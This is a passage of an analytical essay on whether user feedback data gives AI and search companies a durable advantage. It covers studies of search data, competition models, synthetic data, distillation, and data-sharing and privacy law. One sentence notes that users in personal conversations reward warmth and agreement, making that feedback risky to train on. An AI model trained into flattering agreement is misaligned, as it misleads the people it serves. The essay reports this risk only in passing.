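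That is a small gain from the data of a company that dominates the market, but it is consistent with the results for Cliqz. On a logarithmic curve, the gap between two companies depends on the ratio of their data. Google has about eight times Bing's share of desktop searches in the United States, so Bing is only three doublings behind, while Cliqz was many more. By analogy, an AI company with a tenth of the leader's users might hardly notice the disadvantage, while a start-up or a university with far fewer users might find it crippling. Allcott and colleagues warn that this part of their work rests on strong assumptions, including that their findings from new queries also apply to established ones.

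A company may also learn more from each search if it knows more about the searcher. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, analysed about 80 million searches for 67,000 keywords that Yahoo! logged over 32 days in 2010. Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo! had more data on those people, presumably because it could match new searchers with earlier ones who had similar tastes. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raised a keyword's click-through rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, a little less than at Bing. The searches weren't part of an experiment, so the keywords searched by people Yahoo! had more data on may differ in other ways. But the finding weakens the common argument that diminishing returns rule out a data advantage, because a company with more data per user can learn faster from every search even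 if returns diminish for each keyword.

Chat prompts are longer and more varied than search queries, so nearly all of them are rare, which should make the leader's data more valuable than it is in search. But a language model can apply what it learned from one prompt to many others, which should reduce the value of that data. Users also click on a result in a large share of searches, while they give a heart to one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant.

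Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, conclude that conversations are too complex for developers to easily build a self-improving system on the scale of search, and that AI companies' data advantages seem modest. Nine months later, Cursor described a self-improving loop for Composer, in which the edits users keep can serve as feedback, as clicks do in search. Asoni and colleagues had expected feedback loops to grow stronger if companies relied more on their own users' data.

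### Whether a rival with less data can win

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two companies that repeatedly compete on price for the same customers. Each product has a basic value to customers, plus an extra value that grows with the number of past customers until the company has learned all it can. In the basic version of the model, the company that would create more value over time always wins the market, even if it has less data today.

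Suppose an incumbent has learned all it can, and its product is worth $15 a year to each customer. An entrant's product is worth $12 a year at first but could eventually be worth $17, and both cost the same to provide. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the incumbent's product is worth $150 in total. If the entrant's product improves by $1 a year, its total is about $157, so the entrant wins by charging low prices while it learns. If it improves by only 50 cents a year, its total is about $149 and the incumbent keeps the market.

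The incumbent's data therefore gives it time, but whether that is enough to keep its lead depends on how fast the entrant learns and how good its product can become. The entrant also needs investors to cover its early losses, and AI start-ups have found many. The model simplifies the AI market by assuming that all customers choose the same company in each period. A survey of business leaders by Asoni and colleagues found that companies tend to use several AI suppliers at once. A follower can therefore keep collecting feedback without winning the whole market.

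An assistant can also learn about one person, for example by remembering how a user likes reports laid out. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that such memory can make switching to another assistant feel like "a cognitive amputation". In Hagiu and Wright's model, this learning makes it harder for existing customers to leave but gives nobody else a reason to join. The effect is stronger when the assistant also learns from all its users together. People who expect to be tied to an assistant later then have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, because those users' data will improve it. If the pattern at Yahoo! also holds for chat, remembering more about each user would also speed up learning for everyone.

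The feedback loop depends on a better product attracting more users, and in search this link is weak. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 internet users and paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of these, a browser extension put Bing's results in reverse order. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the fall could be due to chance. In a simulation, giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's market share at 88.9%. Trying Bing had a larger effect. Of those who had switched to Bing for $10, a third kept it when they could choose freely after two weeks. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google.

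Programmers seem more willing to switch products than search engine users are, as Claude Code's rapid rise past Cursor in late 2025 suggests. Easy switching strengthens the feedback loop, because better quality quickly brings more users. It also makes a lead easier to lose, because a rival that improves for reasons other than feedback can attract those users, and their feedback, just as quickly.

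ChatGPT offers a partial test of the argument. It reached 100 million users within two months of its release, yet Asoni and colleagues point out that by autumn 2024 many models had matched or passed OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. OpenAI's early lead in users did not prevent this. But votes do little for a model's general knowledge, and OpenAI added its vote-based reward later, in an update to GPT-4o, so the episode is poor evidence about companies that now train heavily on feedback. Farronato has since joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic, and her co-authors have advised Microsoft on competition cases. Both companies would prefer regulators to see a competitive market.

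### Other ways to improve a model

A rival doesn't need the leader's feedback log if it can make the same improvements by other means. Cursor itself trained Composer mainly on simulated tasks with automatic tests, and anyone with enough money and computing power can build more such tasks. The tests can replace user complaints about a program crashing. They are less help with a condolence letter, since no program can check whether the family will find it comforting. Reactions from the leader's users should therefore be hardest to replace in personal and creative conversations. But people in those conversations tend to reward warmth and agreement whether or not the answer serves them, so their feedback may also be the riskiest to train on.

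Companies can also generate training examples with a model. Greylock reports that most businesses can't share real customer data with outside suppliers, so the suppliers have to create synthetic data and simulated workplaces that may not represent the customer accurately. Synthetic data can also cause model collapse, in which errors build up as models train on the output of earlier models. It is therefore a poor substitute for real data when the unusual details of a business matter most, which supports *Echo*'s claim about rare requests. Synthetic data works better when an automatic test can reject bad examples.

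Distillation lets a rival copy what the leader's model learned from users without seeing those users' reactions. If complaints have led a model to write shorter summaries, a rival's model trained on those summaries will also write short ones. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model improved a great deal when trained only on a stronger model's answers. AI companies' terms restrict this kind of copying, and a copy always comes after the original, so distillation is more likely to shorten a lead than to prevent one.

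Better pretraining leaves users with fewer faults to find, so stronger models have less to learn from feedback, but they can use the remaining feedback very well. In the planted-error test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the answers with no message from a user, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 43%. When given a correction that explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 96%, eliminating about two thirds of the errors it had missed without one.

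The leader can use all of these methods too, so they reduce its advantage only when they replace user feedback, as an automatic test can. If better pretraining improved both companies' models equally, the gap between them would stay the same.

### Making the leader share

Governments can try to reduce the advantage by making a company share its data. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 it ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on users' interactions. The order covers companies that compete with Google in search or have a credible plan to do so, which could include an AI company with a search product. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

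Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has let other search engines request data on the queries that Google's users generate. The Act's text refers only to search engines, but in January 2026 the European Commission opened a proceeding on how Google must comply, including whether AI chatbot providers are eligible for the data.

Both measures cover data on what people type into Google and what they click on. That data could help an assistant choose which web pages to read before it answers, but it would reveal little about whether people like the assistant's answers. Neither measure makes OpenAI or Anthropic share votes and corrections from their own products.

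An experiment in China gives some idea of what shared search data is worth. Lei, Chen and Sen, in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a smaller search engine that used the market leader's data. Klein and colleagues report that when it stopped using this data for some users, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%. They support mandatory sharing because of its value for rare queries, though they doubt it would be enough to restore competition. Allcott and colleagues expect mandatory sharing to have hardly any effect on market shares. The disagreement is partly about who receives the data, since a tiny entrant has much more to gain from it than Bing.

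Having to share data can also weaken a company's incentive to collect it. Companies often offer a product at a loss because they expect to profit from what they learn from its users. In Hagiu and Wright's model, companies that expect to have to share their data compete less aggressively for customers, who may end up worse off. An AI company might likewise make its free version less generous.

Privacy is a more immediate obstacle. A query that contains a person's name and a disease can identify someone even without an account number. The European law therefore requires Google to make personal data anonymous before sharing it. One way is to release only queries that many people have typed, but this removes the rare queries from which small search engines would learn the most. The conflict would be worse for chat, where a single conversation can include a user's job, illness and family quarrels.

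Volunteers can pool feedback without any law. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their 1,000 real complaints from the ShareLM collection, which combines donated chats with other open conversation datasets. University groups can study and train on such pools, which could help most with rare tasks if enough specialists contributed. But many of the answers come from old models, and volunteers who know that strangers will read a conversation may leave out the most revealing parts. Donors can also consent only for themselves, so someone who donates a chat about a message from their sister shares her words without her consent. Nobody can reliably withdraw a public dataset once others have copied it.

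Data portability would instead let users take their own records with them. European data protection law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to a company, though it may not cover what the company has inferred about them. For an assistant, this could include the memory it has built up about the user, which is what makes switching hard. With that history, a new assistant wouldn't need months to learn about the user, but its company would still lack the data that the market leader has from millions of other people. It could get such data only if a great many users switched and let it train on their histories. Each export would also put years of private conversations into a single file, so a thief who got into someone's account could take them all at once.
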